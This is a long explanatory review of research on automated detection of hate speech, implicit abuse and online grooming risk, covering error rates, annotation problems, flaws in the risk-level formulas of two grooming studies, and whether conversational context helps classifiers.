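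To see how annotators affect the labels, Sap and colleagues asked a new group to rate 1,351 tweets. Annotators who were told nothing about dialect or race judged that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the writer's likely race. Annotators, like classifiers, usually see posts without context, so they have to guess what is missing, and some of the associations between words and labels come from those guesses.

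### Quoting hate to reject it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to people who repeat a hateful claim in order to reject it. They paired harmful statements with such replies. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

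The table gives error rates on hate speech, in percent. HateBERT and RoBERTa are fine-tuned transformers related to BERT, and Perspective is Google's moderation tool.

| | False alarms on replies | Missed hateful statements |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |

All five systems made both kinds of error. Most margins of error are 5 to 10 points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. HateBERT's miss rate is surprising because the model was trained on ToxiGen, which focuses on implicit hate.

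These results also count against the simplest version of the word-spotting claim. A classifier that reacted only to the shared phrases would flag replies about as often as the statements they answer. RoBERTa flagged 73% of the hateful statements and 18% of the replies, so it must have used other information, which could include other words.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies when it answered this question incorrectly and 4.5% when it answered correctly. Confusion about mentions may have caused some of the false alarms, but the same replies may simply be hard for both tasks.

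With suitable training data, language models can learn a similar distinction. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 2,000 posts that commit a subtle act of racism and 1,264 in which Black users describe experiencing one. Both kinds of post mention many of the same stereotypes. Neural language models told them apart with up to 95.4% accuracy, outperforming models based on short word sequences. Since the training and test posts came from the same collection, the models may have relied partly on the style of personal stories.

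HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, tests 29 such abilities one at a time. They were chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. The suite includes both hateful and harmless posts, so it can expose misses and false alarms. It revealed serious weaknesses in fine-tuned transformers and two commercial tools.

Training on the tests themselves doesn't solve the problem. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned classifiers on parts of HateCheck and found that they did worse on ordinary hate speech data. They concluded that the classifiers had overfitted to the kind of text in HateCheck. Training on one test helped mostly with other tests of the same class.

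### Hate speech without the explicit words

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus to study hate speech that keyword searches miss. They collected tweets from the accounts of US hate groups, then discarded those that an existing classifier labeled offensive or that contained a word from lists of slurs and profanity. In the finished corpus, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contained profanity.

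The researchers trained several classifiers to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. They fully fine-tuned the BERT models but did not train them on sentence pairs, as is done for a typical sentence encoder. For one version, they paraphrased training tweets by translating them into another language and back, then added the results to the training data. They also tested Perspective without further training. The scores are percentages for the implicit hate class.

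| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Short word sequences | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| BERT with paraphrases | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 |

BERT found no more of the implicit hate than the classifier based on word sequences, but a larger share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Only the version with paraphrases also found more of the implicit hate.

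A classifier based on word sequences still identified two thirds of the hateful tweets after the researchers had removed the explicit words. Other words can also predict the label, as "football" did in the earlier dataset, and ElSherief and colleagues had selected tweets that contained words typical of each group's ideology. When they examined false alarms, they found that their models flagged too many tweets that named certain groups or discussed diversity. The corpus therefore provides evidence of both misses and false alarms, and it still rewards word spotting even with the slurs removed.

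The results by category seem to contradict the claim that classifiers miss veiled threats. The version of BERT with paraphrases missed only 5.5% of threatening tweets, the lowest rate of any category, but missed 36.3% of tweets that incite violence by celebrating a group's power or praising known hate groups.

How ElSherief and colleagues collected the threats may explain this. They started with 57, too few to train on, and expanded the set to 666. Some of the added tweets were ones a BERT classifier had picked out as likely threats, and others came from existing datasets. They expanded the categories for irony and claims of inferiority in the same way. These three categories have the lowest miss rates, between 5.5% and 12.3%, compared with 23.3% to 36.3% for the other three main categories. ElSherief and colleagues warned that tweets chosen by a classifier may be easier to classify and that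 those from existing datasets may contain misleading cues. A low miss rate on threats that BERT helped to find is therefore weak evidence that it would find others.

All the classifiers described so far in this section date from before 2025, so their error rates don't show how well the newest moderation systems perform. The encoders in Sun and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which beat word counts only modestly on implicit hate speech, also predate 2025.

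### Other explanations for the misses

Wrong labels may also explain some of the misses on implicit hate. In the Implicit Hate Corpus, trained research assistants checked the 4,909 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as implicit hate and rejected 15%, leaving 4,153. Even if another 15% of the remaining labels were wrong, and BERT had correctly treated all of those tweets as harmless, that would explain less than half of its misses, since it missed 34% of the tweets labelled as implicit hate.

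Disagreement between annotators is harder to dismiss, because there may be no correct label. All three crowdworkers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. The assistants' agreement on categories was 0.61 at first and 0.55 later, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For X-Sensitive, Antypas and colleagues merged hate speech with other attacks because annotators couldn't reliably separate the two. This disagreement limits how well any classifier can score, but it can't explain why a classifier does much worse than an individual annotator on the same labels.

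Rarity could also explain why classifiers miss indirect abuse when a dataset has only 57 veiled threats, but not why they miss implicit hate as a whole in ElSherief and colleagues' experiment, where it made up over a third of the examples. Results on X-Sensitive also suggest that rarity isn't the full explanation. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an F1 of 81.6 on sexual content, which made up 9.7% of the posts, but only 60.6 on attacks, which made up 17.3%. It reached 88.9 on profanity, which a classifier can recognise largely from a list. Perspective showed a similar gap, with 89.0 on profanity and 64.0 on attacks. The dataset doesn't separate explicit from implicit attacks, so the gap could have several causes, including disagreement about what counts as an attack. Each particular way of hinting can also be rare even when implicit abuse is common.

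The remaining explanation is that the classifier lacks knowledge of the world. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 tweets that BERT missed and found that 15% contained coded symbols, 11% required common sense about social norms, 25% depended on how the tweet portrayed a person or group, and another 15% involved irony. These problems need different remedies, and Wiegand's position paper *Implicitly abusive language* recommends studying each subtype of implicit abuse separately.

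*Oddballs and Misfits* (Wiegand and Ruppenhofer, 2024) covers one type of harmful content, sentences that portray a group as odd without using a negative word. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about an unspecified "they", such as "They eat cereal with water", and one of the researchers wrote a normal counterpart for each. The classifier had to tell odd behaviour from normal. At first, words such as "rarely" predicted the label, so the researchers replaced the sentences that contained them.

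Without these cues, the F1 of a bag-of-words baseline fell from 67.3 to 48.8, about what guessing would achieve. BERT fell from 77.1 to 68.7, while DeBERTa, a newer transformer with more extensive training, fell only from 87.0 to 83.4. Telltale words had therefore raised all three scores, but they helped the strongest model least. An individual annotator scored 94.2, so disagreement among annotators can't account for most of BERT's errors.

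Wiegand and Ruppenhofer then asked GPT-4 whether each behaviour was common in Western society and added its answer to the sentence, which raised DeBERTa's F1 from 83.4 to 93.3. Adding a paraphrase of similar length raised it only to 85.6, so most of the gain came from the information in the answer. ElSherief and colleagues had tried to supply knowledge by matching words in tweets to entries in general databases, but this lowered F1 slightly. A general entry about a group may not help a classifier much when an insult depends on a particular habit being unusual.

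Finally, the researchers replaced "they" with the names of seven groups and asked members of each group whether the sentences were abusive. They also collected real tweets of the same kind. The table gives macro F1 for detecting the abuse:

| | Invented sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on earlier implicit-abuse data | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa trained on the sentences about "they" | 73.7 | 68.8 |
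| The same, with GPT-4's answers added | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| An individual annotator | 82.5 | 82.6 |

On the tweets, more suitable training data raised the score by 7 points and GPT-4's answers raised it by another 6, but it was still 7.5 points below the annotator's. The earlier training data came from seven datasets of implicit abuse, so training on implicit examples in general was not enough. The new data matched the test much more closely because both concerned odd behaviour. A developer who wanted to catch veiled threats would probably need to train the classifier on examples of them.

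## The grooming-risk studies and what they show

The most direct argument that fine-tuned sentence encoders miss indirect speech acts comes from two Purdue University studies of grooming conversations. One, by Bihani and colleagues, covers risk scores, and its companion, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, covers risk levels. In both studies, the researchers attribute their models' errors to indirect language, but they did not measure how indirect the language was.

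### Victims, decoys and police officers

Conversations between offenders and real children are hard to get, so most researchers train grooming detectors on chats in which an adult posed as a child. The adult is either a civilian volunteer, called a decoy, or a police officer. The Purdue studies are unusual because they also use chats with real victims.

Their labels come from a 2021 doctoral thesis by Tatiana Ringenberg, a co-author of the first study. In *The DVL in the Details*, she explains why stings may be poor substitutes for real cases. Decoys and officers want evidence, so they often respond positively to remarks that would normally seem awkward or inappropriate, and they face limits on what they can bring up themselves.

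*Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) describes what appears to be the same collection, with 20 chats from each group. Decoy chats averaged 1,425 lines, victim chats 523 and police chats 257. Six of the 14 grooming features the researchers compared occurred in significantly different shares of the three groups' chats, and all six were most common in the decoy chats.

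They also noticed that decoys and officers pressed offenders to state their intentions explicitly, which they did not see in the victim chats. They noticed this while reading the chats and did not count it, but it is a specific reason to distrust sting data. If stings turn hints into open statements, a classifier trained on sting chats can rely on explicit words more than it could in real cases.

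The Purdue studies trained a separate model for each group and evaluated it on chats from that same group. They report no results for a model trained on decoy chats and tested on victim chats.

### How the risk score works

Both studies divide the chats into windows of consecutive messages, three in the first study and four in the second. The risk score of a window $c$ is the sum of its scores for twelve grooming strategies:

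$$r(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i(c), \qquad s_i(c) \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

A strategy scores 1 if it is fully present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent. A window's score is the sum, so one full strategy and two partial ones score 2. The score depends on how many strategies occur together, not on how serious each one is or how indirectly the offender expressed it. For example, one strategy's definition covers both implicit and overt threats.

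The half points are the least reliable part of the labels. Ringenberg and colleagues had two people label six chats, and the two agreed on more than 80% of the labels, counting only full scores. One of them then labelled the remaining 51 chats alone. The researchers had introduced half points to help the annotators discuss unclear cases, and a message could get one just for leading up to a strategy. They warned that anyone who analysed the half points would need to measure agreement on them too. The later studies add the half points into the risk score but report no new measure of agreement, so some of the models' errors may reflect noise in the labels.

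### Risk levels that don't follow from the formulas

To compare results at different degrees of risk, both studies sort the scores into moderate, significant and severe. They use fuzzy categories, which means that a score can belong partly to several levels at once. The degree of membership comes from a bell curve:

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu_{\text{moderate}} &= \varphi(r-0.2)^{0.2}\\
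\mu_{\text{significant}} &= \varphi(r-1)\\
\mu_{\text{severe}} &= \varphi(r-2)^{2}
\end{aligned}
$$

A window then gets the highest level in which its membership exceeds 0.5.

These formulas can't produce the three levels in the results. The bell curve peaks at $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, so membership in the significant level never reaches the 0.5 cutoff. Membership in the severe level peaks at the square of that number, about 0.16, so only the moderate level can pass.

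The researchers may have left out the constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which would make every curve peak at 1. But then even a window with no strategies would count as significant, because its membership in that level would be $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. Choosing the level with the largest membership instead of using a cut works better for low scores but fails for high ones. The table shows the level each rule assigns.

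| Risk score | As printed | Without the constant | Without the constant, largest membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.5 | Moderate | Significant | Moderate |
| 1 | Moderate | Significant | Significant |
| 1.5 | Moderate | Severe | Significant |
| 2 | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| 2.5 | None | Severe | Severe |
| 3 or more | None | None | Moderate |

Under both corrected rules, no severe window scores above 2.5, so a model that predicted zero for all of them would have an average squared error of at most 6.25. The first study reports 6.6 to 9.1. Under those rules, errors that large would require some predictions below 0 or above 4, but the second study describes the problem as risk scores that were much too low. The severe level therefore probably included windows with scores of 3 or more. If so, "severe" covers a wide range at the top of the scale, while the other two levels share a narrow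 range near zero.

The errors in the formulas don't invalidate the models' predictions, but they leave the boundaries between the levels unknown, so another team could not reproduce the levels from the published description.

### Squared error on severe windows

In the first study, Bihani and colleagues added a linear layer to Sentence-BERT and fine-tuned the model to predict the risk score, using five passes through the data. The table gives the average squared error. A prediction that is wrong by 3 points has a squared error of 9.

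| | Police officers | Real victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.88 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Significant | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| Severe | 6.59 | 9.10 | 7.76 |
| Overall | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.22 |

The error on severe windows is three to seven times as high as on moderate ones. A model with an error of 9.10 is typically off by about 3 points, which is large because the second study found at most five strategies together. The victim model had the highest error of any model on severe windows, but not overall.

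A model trained to minimize squared error can also make large errors at the top of a scale if it lacks the information to separate high-scoring windows from more common low-scoring ones. Suppose four windows look the same to the model, but three have a score of 1 and the fourth has a score of 5. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is their mean, 2, which is off by 1 on each of the first three windows and by 3 on the fourth.

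Even a model that ignored the text could produce a similar pattern. In an invented set of 100 windows, 50 score 0, 20 score 1 and 30 score 4. A model that always predicts the average, 1.4, has a squared error of 1.96 on the lowest group, 0.16 on the middle one and 6.76 on the highest. Its overall error is 3.04, close to the errors in the study.

Sentence-BERT learned something, since its predictions distinguished moderate windows from severe ones, though not moderate from significant. It is hard to judge how much it learned because the study doesn't report the error of a constant prediction or the variance of the scores.

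The rarity of severe windows is a less convincing explanation for the errors. If the overall figure is an average over all windows, severe windows must make up roughly 36% to 44% of the police data, 27% of the victim data and 24% to 31% of the decoy data. The highest scores could still be rare within the severe level.

### The middle level is the hardest

The second study fine-tuned three sentence encoders, built from BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, to predict the level directly. Each cell in the table lists their F1 scores in that order.

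| | Police officers | Real victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.83, 0.84, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.86 |
| Significant | 0.47, 0.49, 0.46 | 0.39, 0.43, 0.42 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Severe | 0.53, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.68, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.71, 0.67 |
| Average | 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.68, 0.67, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 |

The score of 0.53 for severe windows in police chats is probably a misprint. The average of 0.83, 0.47 and 0.53 is 0.61, but the study gives 0.70, which would require a severe score of about 0.80. The other eight averages match their component scores to within rounding.

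Apart from that figure, the encoders' F1 was 0.25 to 0.44 higher on severe windows than on significant ones. This doesn't fit well with the indirect-speech explanation. If offenders become more indirect as they combine more strategies, and encoders miss indirect speech, F1 should be lowest at the severe level.

A middle level is harder to predict simply because it has neighbours on both sides. If each level had 100 windows and a classifier misclassified 20 across each boundary in each direction, it would get 80 moderate, 60 significant and 80 severe windows right, for F1 scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. The real gap is larger, so something else must contribute, such as a shortage of significant windows or unreliable half points near the boundaries.

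The two studies measure different things, which could explain why they seem to disagree about which level is hardest. If a window has a risk score of 5 and the first model predicts 2, the squared error is 9. A classifier with a similar bias toward low scores could still correctly place the same window in the severe level. The first study's errors on severe windows are therefore compatible with the second study's fairly good F1 scores.

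Some of the second study's errors would still matter in practice. In decoy chats, the models misclassified more than 40% of significant and severe windows, and the study reports that they sometimes assigned severe windows to the lowest level. Changing the encoder barely changed the averages, so the problem isn't specific to BERT. However, the three encoders are similar in design and learned from the same labels.

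### Unfamiliar words

The second study offers another explanation for the errors alongside indirect speech. Offenders misspell words, abbreviate them and use emojis, so their messages contain many out-of-vocabulary words, meaning words that are missing from some reference list. The study argues that these words cause the models to miss severe risk. It compares the three groups:

| | Police officers | Real victims | Decoys |
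|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Out-of-vocabulary rate | 26.7% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Out-of-vocabulary words per chunk of messages | 4.85 | 4.88 | 6.48 |

Decoy chats have the most unfamiliar words and the lowest F1, as the explanation predicts. But victim chats have the lowest rate of unfamiliar words and only the second-highest F1. The number of unfamiliar words per chunk does match the F1 order, with fewer words going with higher F1, though police and victim chats differ by just 0.03 words. With three groups, a measure unrelated to F1 would have a one in six chance of matching that order.

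A better test would check whether, within one group, the windows that the models misclassified contained more unfamiliar words than those they classified correctly. The study reports that they did, but it gives figures only for whole groups and doesn't specify which vocabulary it used. Encoders like these split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so a misspelling may be harder to interpret but remains in the input.

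Even if unfamiliar words caused the errors, the errors would be evidence of a different weakness from missing indirect speech acts, because a misspelled request is still direct. A developer could address misspellings with a spelling corrector or more training on chat language, but neither would give the classifier the reasoning needed to understand a hint.

Each prediction also appears to depend on little text. If a chunk is a four-message window, dividing the number of unfamiliar words by their rate gives an average window length of about 18 to 24 words.

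### Was indirect speech the cause?

The evidence for indirect speech comes from Bihani and colleagues' reading of their model's errors. They examined severe windows that the model had scored badly and found that many contained no openly sexual or predatory language. They don't say how many windows they examined or how often the correctly scored ones also lacked such language. If 70% of all severe windows lacked it, and its absence made no difference to the model, about 70% of the errors would lack it too.

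A message without explicit language can still be direct. "Don't tell anyone about the surprise party" is a direct request for secrecy made entirely of innocent words. To test for indirect speech, annotators would have to label each request or threat as direct or indirect. Researchers could then compare the model's errors on direct and indirect messages with the same risk score.

Both studies attribute the errors to shortcuts and cite the survey by Bihani and Rayz in support. But neither includes a bag-of-words baseline to show how accurate a classifier would be using word counts alone, and neither measures which words influenced the predictions. Other research does both for related tasks.

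In *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?*, Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2022) compared word-count classifiers with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on decoy chats. An expert labelled 6,772 messages from offenders for eleven kinds of behaviour. The best word-count classifiers reached an average F1 of 33%, while RoBERTa reached 53%. For ten of the eleven behaviours, RoBERTa needed only 50 labelled examples to beat a word-count classifier trained on the full set. It must therefore have used more than word counts, although the researchers had removed common function words, which can help to mark a request, from the word-count classifiers' input.

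Cook and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts when they read the predictions. For one behaviour, RoBERTa seemed to have learned to flag short words of agreement, which caused many false alarms. For another, it recognised conspicuous examples but missed those that were more ordinary. The Purdue studies describe these kinds of error, but again the expert hadn't labelled which messages were indirect.

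In a separate paper, *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz measured the influence of individual words. They fine-tuned five language models on eight public datasets, including tweets labelled for hate and irony, and used a method from Du and colleagues to find predictions in which the most influential words were also strongly associated with the predicted label. These made up 92% to 95% of predictions on the hate dataset and 72% to 86% on the irony dataset.

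These percentages overstate the problem, because the matching words include very common ones and ones that are good evidence for the label. Fine-tuning also doesn't always increase reliance on such words. In some cases, predictions of this kind became less frequent after fine-tuning, especially on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The Purdue studies show that fine-tuned encoders can differ widely from human annotators on windows with many grooming strategies, including in chats with real victims. It is unclear which group of chats is hardest, because all three encoders in the second study scored lowest on decoy chats, while the first study's overall error was smallest on those chats. Indirect speech is a plausible cause of some of the errors the two studies describe, but cautious prediction, uncertain labels and unfamiliar words could explain much of the same pattern.

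The dataset is small, with 20 chats per group, so a few unusual offenders could affect the results considerably. The three-message windows also overlap, and neighbouring windows share two messages. Neither study reports how the windows were divided between training and testing. If windows from the same chat ended up in both sets, some test messages could also have appeared in the training data, and the models would then perform worse on new chats than reported.

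### Newer work on detection

No one appears to have published a replication of either study. Bihani completed a dissertation in 2025 on how language models detect grooming and coercion. Other researchers have turned to questions that can't be studied with the Purdue data, such as how often a detector would raise false alarms, since every window in that data comes from a grooming conversation.

The full test set in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) includes 11,733 ordinary chats alongside 69 grooming chats. A detector that caught all 69 but wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary chats would raise 117 false alarms, and only 37% of its warnings would be correct. Some of the ordinary chats are sexual conversations between consenting adults, which a detector based on explicit words would probably flag.

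An and colleagues blame many errors on labels that apply to a whole chat. Risky messages are often sparse, so a training segment from a grooming chat may be harmless but still have the grooming label. Their system learns from labels on individual messages. A second stage of training rewards it for raising the alarm early and penalises it for doing so before anything risky has happened. They report much better early detection than with previous methods. The Purdue studies already label individual messages, so whole-chat labels don't explain their errors.

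Counting every alarm in a grooming chat as correct would reward random alarms, because grooming chats in this test set average 2,050 messages and ordinary ones 36. A system that raised an alarm at random on 1% of messages would flag nearly every grooming chat but only about 30% of the ordinary ones. An and colleagues therefore count an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if it comes at a risky message.

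Large language models can raise false alarms too. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, collected 3,840 answers from six popular models about conversations between real people. The models sometimes identified grooming in even the most harmless conversations. Newer models may do better, but a fix for missed hints would create a different problem if it made a detector flag ordinary friendliness.

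In *Luring as a Proxy*, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) asked whether training on other manipulative language could make up for the shortage of grooming data. They fine-tuned BERT on twelve collections, including threats, advertisements and flirtatious messages, and tested it on 500 decoy chats and 500 everyday conversations. Flirtatious messages were closest to the grooming chats in topic and meaning, but the model trained on them scored 50%, the same as guessing. The model trained on threats reached 99% when the researchers classified each conversation by its highest-scoring window.

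Two other scores weaken that result as evidence that a model can learn to recognise threats in one setting and manipulation in another. By the same measure, a model trained on social engineering scored 6%, and one trained on persuasive dialogues scored 2%. On a balanced test, a score of 2% means that the model separated the two kinds of conversation almost perfectly but reversed the labels. The decoy chats are real and informal, while some of the everyday conversations are synthetic, so differences in style may be enough to tell them apart. Fan and colleagues found that toxicity and style were more useful than topic or meaning, and they say that the reversed labels need further study.

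An and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both relied on decoy chats for their grooming examples, and Fan and colleagues describe theirs as outdated. Street, Ihianle and Lotfi (2026), in *Developing an extended online grooming dataset*, still describe data scarcity as a recurring problem. Virginia Tech's *Project Overview* lists a study of how adult volunteers posing as teenagers differ from real teenagers in risky online conversations, which may provide a direct comparison between decoy chats and real ones.

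## Whether conversational context helps

The grooming models worked on windows of three or four messages, but most abuse classifiers receive a single message. Giving these classifiers the rest of the conversation has so far been less help in catching hints than one might expect.

### What each kind of context can settle

The message "I know where your car is" is an offer of help if the recipient has just written "I've been round this car park twice", but it is probably a threat if they have just written "You're not getting another penny from me". Other kinds of context, besides earlier turns, could also show which is meant.

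| Kind of context | In this exchange | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Whether the other person was lost or refusing to pay | Replies, such as refusals, agreement and threats |
| Who is speaking to whom | Whether the sender is a debt collector or a friend who paid for the pizza | Veiled threats, teasing and insults that group members use among themselves |
| Topic or article | Whether the thread is about stadium parking or unpaid debts | Comments that don't name their subject, and implied stereotypes |
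| Background knowledge | That someone else who didn't pay found their tyres slashed | One-off hints and coded wording |
| Written rule | Whether the platform bans veiled threats or only stated ones | Deciding whether the act breaks the rule |

An encoder may already have some background knowledge, but the other kinds of context have to be supplied with the message. The written rule doesn't help anyone interpret the message. Two moderators can agree that the sender is threatening to damage the car and still reach different decisions if they apply different rules.

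*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, treats context as part of what makes a message toxic. On that view, "I know where your car is" has no correct label until someone specifies the setting and the audience.

### How often context changes a label

Context rarely changes whether people label a randomly chosen comment toxic. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. Only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which the group with context labelled nine toxic and four harmless. Only three people in each group judged each comment, so some labels would probably have differed even if both groups had seen the same thing.

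Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had annotators relabel 10,000 comments from news sites with the previous comment visible. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. Seeing the previous comment lowered the share of annotators who found a comment toxic in 24.3% of cases and raised it in 9.6%. In one of the paper's examples, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until the reader learns that the previous post asked for the title of a film.

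Context changed the labels more for tweets. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding thread, then had the same pool label them alone about three months later. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw the thread. With the thread, the number of abusive labels was 42% lower for tweets that had one earlier tweet and 56% lower for those that had six or more.

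Context also weakened the correlation between profanity and the abusive label, from 0.77 for tweets alone to 0.39 for tweets in their threads. Annotators who see isolated messages therefore seem to rely on telltale words, as classifiers do.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found the largest change, in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. They collected 6,846 pairs of a Reddit comment and its reply, and asked annotators whether the reply was hateful, neutral or counterspeech, which challenges someone else's hate. Seeing the first comment changed 38.3% of the labels. Of the replies that annotators called hateful after reading the first comment, a second group, who saw only the reply, called 34.2% neutral. (The paper's text describes this change in the opposite direction, but its table gives percentages of the labels assigned with context.) For example, the reply "A brick is more effective"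 could be harmless advice if read without the first comment, which wished for a woman to be hit with a chair.

How Yu and colleagues built their dataset explains part of the difference between 5% and 38%. They searched for pairs of comments in which at least one contained a word from a list of hate words, so far more of the conversations were hostile. Counterspeech also depends on another comment by definition, and annotators who saw only the reply recognised 26.2% of it. Disagreement between the two groups of annotators probably also accounts for some of the changes.

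### What classifiers gain

A fair test of context requires labels from annotators who saw the conversation and two versions of the same classifier, one trained with the earlier text and one without. Two of these studies trained classifiers this way. The Wikipedia figures in the table are the percentage probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50. The Reddit figures are F1 scores averaged over the three labels, weighted by each label's frequency.

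| | Message alone | With the previous comment |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BERT | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Wikipedia, Perspective | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Reddit, RoBERTa | 58 | 61 |
| Reddit, RoBERTa with extra training | 61 | 64 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that conversational context gave no statistically significant gain on Wikipedia comments. They could easily have missed a gain, because each test set contained only about 30 toxic comments.

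On Reddit, RoBERTa's recall on hateful replies rose from 55% to 62% with no loss of precision. A classifier that misses hints needs this kind of improvement. But the paper does not mark the first 3-point gain in F1 as statistically significant. It does mark the best model as significantly better than the simplest one, but about half of that 6-point difference came from the extra training.

Yu and colleagues also examined the errors. Of those that adding the previous comment fixed, 48% involved replies that lacked information on their own, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. Among 200 errors that the best model still made with the previous comment, 27% involved rhetorical questions, a common kind of indirect speech act that makes a claim or delivers an insult in the form of a question.

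Menini and colleagues report that BERT's macro F1 fell from 89.3 on single tweets to between 75.6 and 76.6 on tweets with their threads. But the labels changed along with the input, and the researchers didn't test a classifier given single tweets against the labels from annotators who saw the thread. The drop therefore shows that those labels are harder to predict, perhaps because profanity is a weaker clue to them, but not whether the thread helped or hurt BERT.

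Other results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which article titles, usernames and previous comments improved performance by 2 to 6 points, and others in which context made little difference or reduced performance. *Context Matters* (2025) found that four classifiers improved substantially when given features of the tweet being answered. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse aimed at chatbots, two simpler classifiers got worse as the researchers added more turns.

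### Why the gains are small

Part of the explanation is that overall accuracy can hide a large improvement on a small share of messages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test messages need context to be labelled reliably. A single-message classifier gets 20 of them right, a context-aware one gets 35, and the two do equally well on the rest. The context-aware classifier halves the errors on those 50 messages, from 30 to 15, but its overall accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points higher.

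If the annotators never saw the conversation, the 50 messages have the wrong labels. The better classifier loses credit for 35 correct answers and the other for 20, so the better classifier's measured accuracy is 1.5 points lower than the other's instead of higher.

Xenos and colleagues tested for this effect by giving Perspective the previous comment and measuring how far its scores were from those of annotators who had also seen that comment. Across all 10,000 comments, adding the previous comment made no visible difference. It reduced the error on comments where context had changed the share of toxic votes by at least 0.2. But context had mostly lowered that share, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores could have produced some of the gain.

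Showing annotators more of the thread doesn't always solve the labelling problem. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues provided more than the previous comment in early trials, workers tended to ignore the context altogether. Menini and colleagues capped the input to their BERT classifier at 256 tokens, so the longest threads may not have fitted.

Mean pooling causes a further problem for sentence encoders. If a thread has $n$ tokens and the decisive turn has $m$ of them, the embedding is

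$$h = \frac{m}{n}\,h_{\text{turn}} + \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)h_{\text{rest}}$$

where $h_{\text{turn}}$ and $h_{\text{rest}}$ are the averages over the decisive turn and over everything else. An eight-token turn makes up a third of the embedding in a 24-token exchange, but 2% in a 400-token thread. Attention can offset this by carrying information from one turn into the token vectors of another before pooling. Older averaged word vectors lack that mechanism, and when Menini and colleagues put a tweet and its thread into a single vector of this kind, their simplest classifier did worse than with two separate vectors.

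Separate vectors prevent the dilution but create another difficulty. Let $u$ be the embedding of the earlier comment and $v$ that of the reply. A linear head gives the pair the score

$$s = w_1 \cdot u + w_2 \cdot v + b$$

Two earlier comments, one hateful and one condemning hate, can each get the reply "Exactly" or "Rubbish". "Exactly" is harmful after the hateful comment, and "Rubbish" is harmful after the condemnation. The other two pairs are harmless. The scores of the two harmful pairs add up to the same total as those of the two harmless pairs, because each total includes both comments and both replies once. The harmful pairs therefore can't both score above the threshold while the harmless pairs both score below it, so this head must get at least one of the four wrong.

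A model that processes both comments together, as BERT can, doesn't have this limit. In Menini and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier on separate vectors was 3 points behind BERT on single tweets and 10 to 13 points behind on tweets with context. The change in labels may explain some of the wider gap, but appending an embedding of the thread to a linear probe probably won't help much.

### Models that read a written policy

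A generative language model can process the thread, the message and the moderation rules together. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) describe OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was built for this. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about it and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and Turk caution that a policy in the prompt doesn't fully control what a model does.

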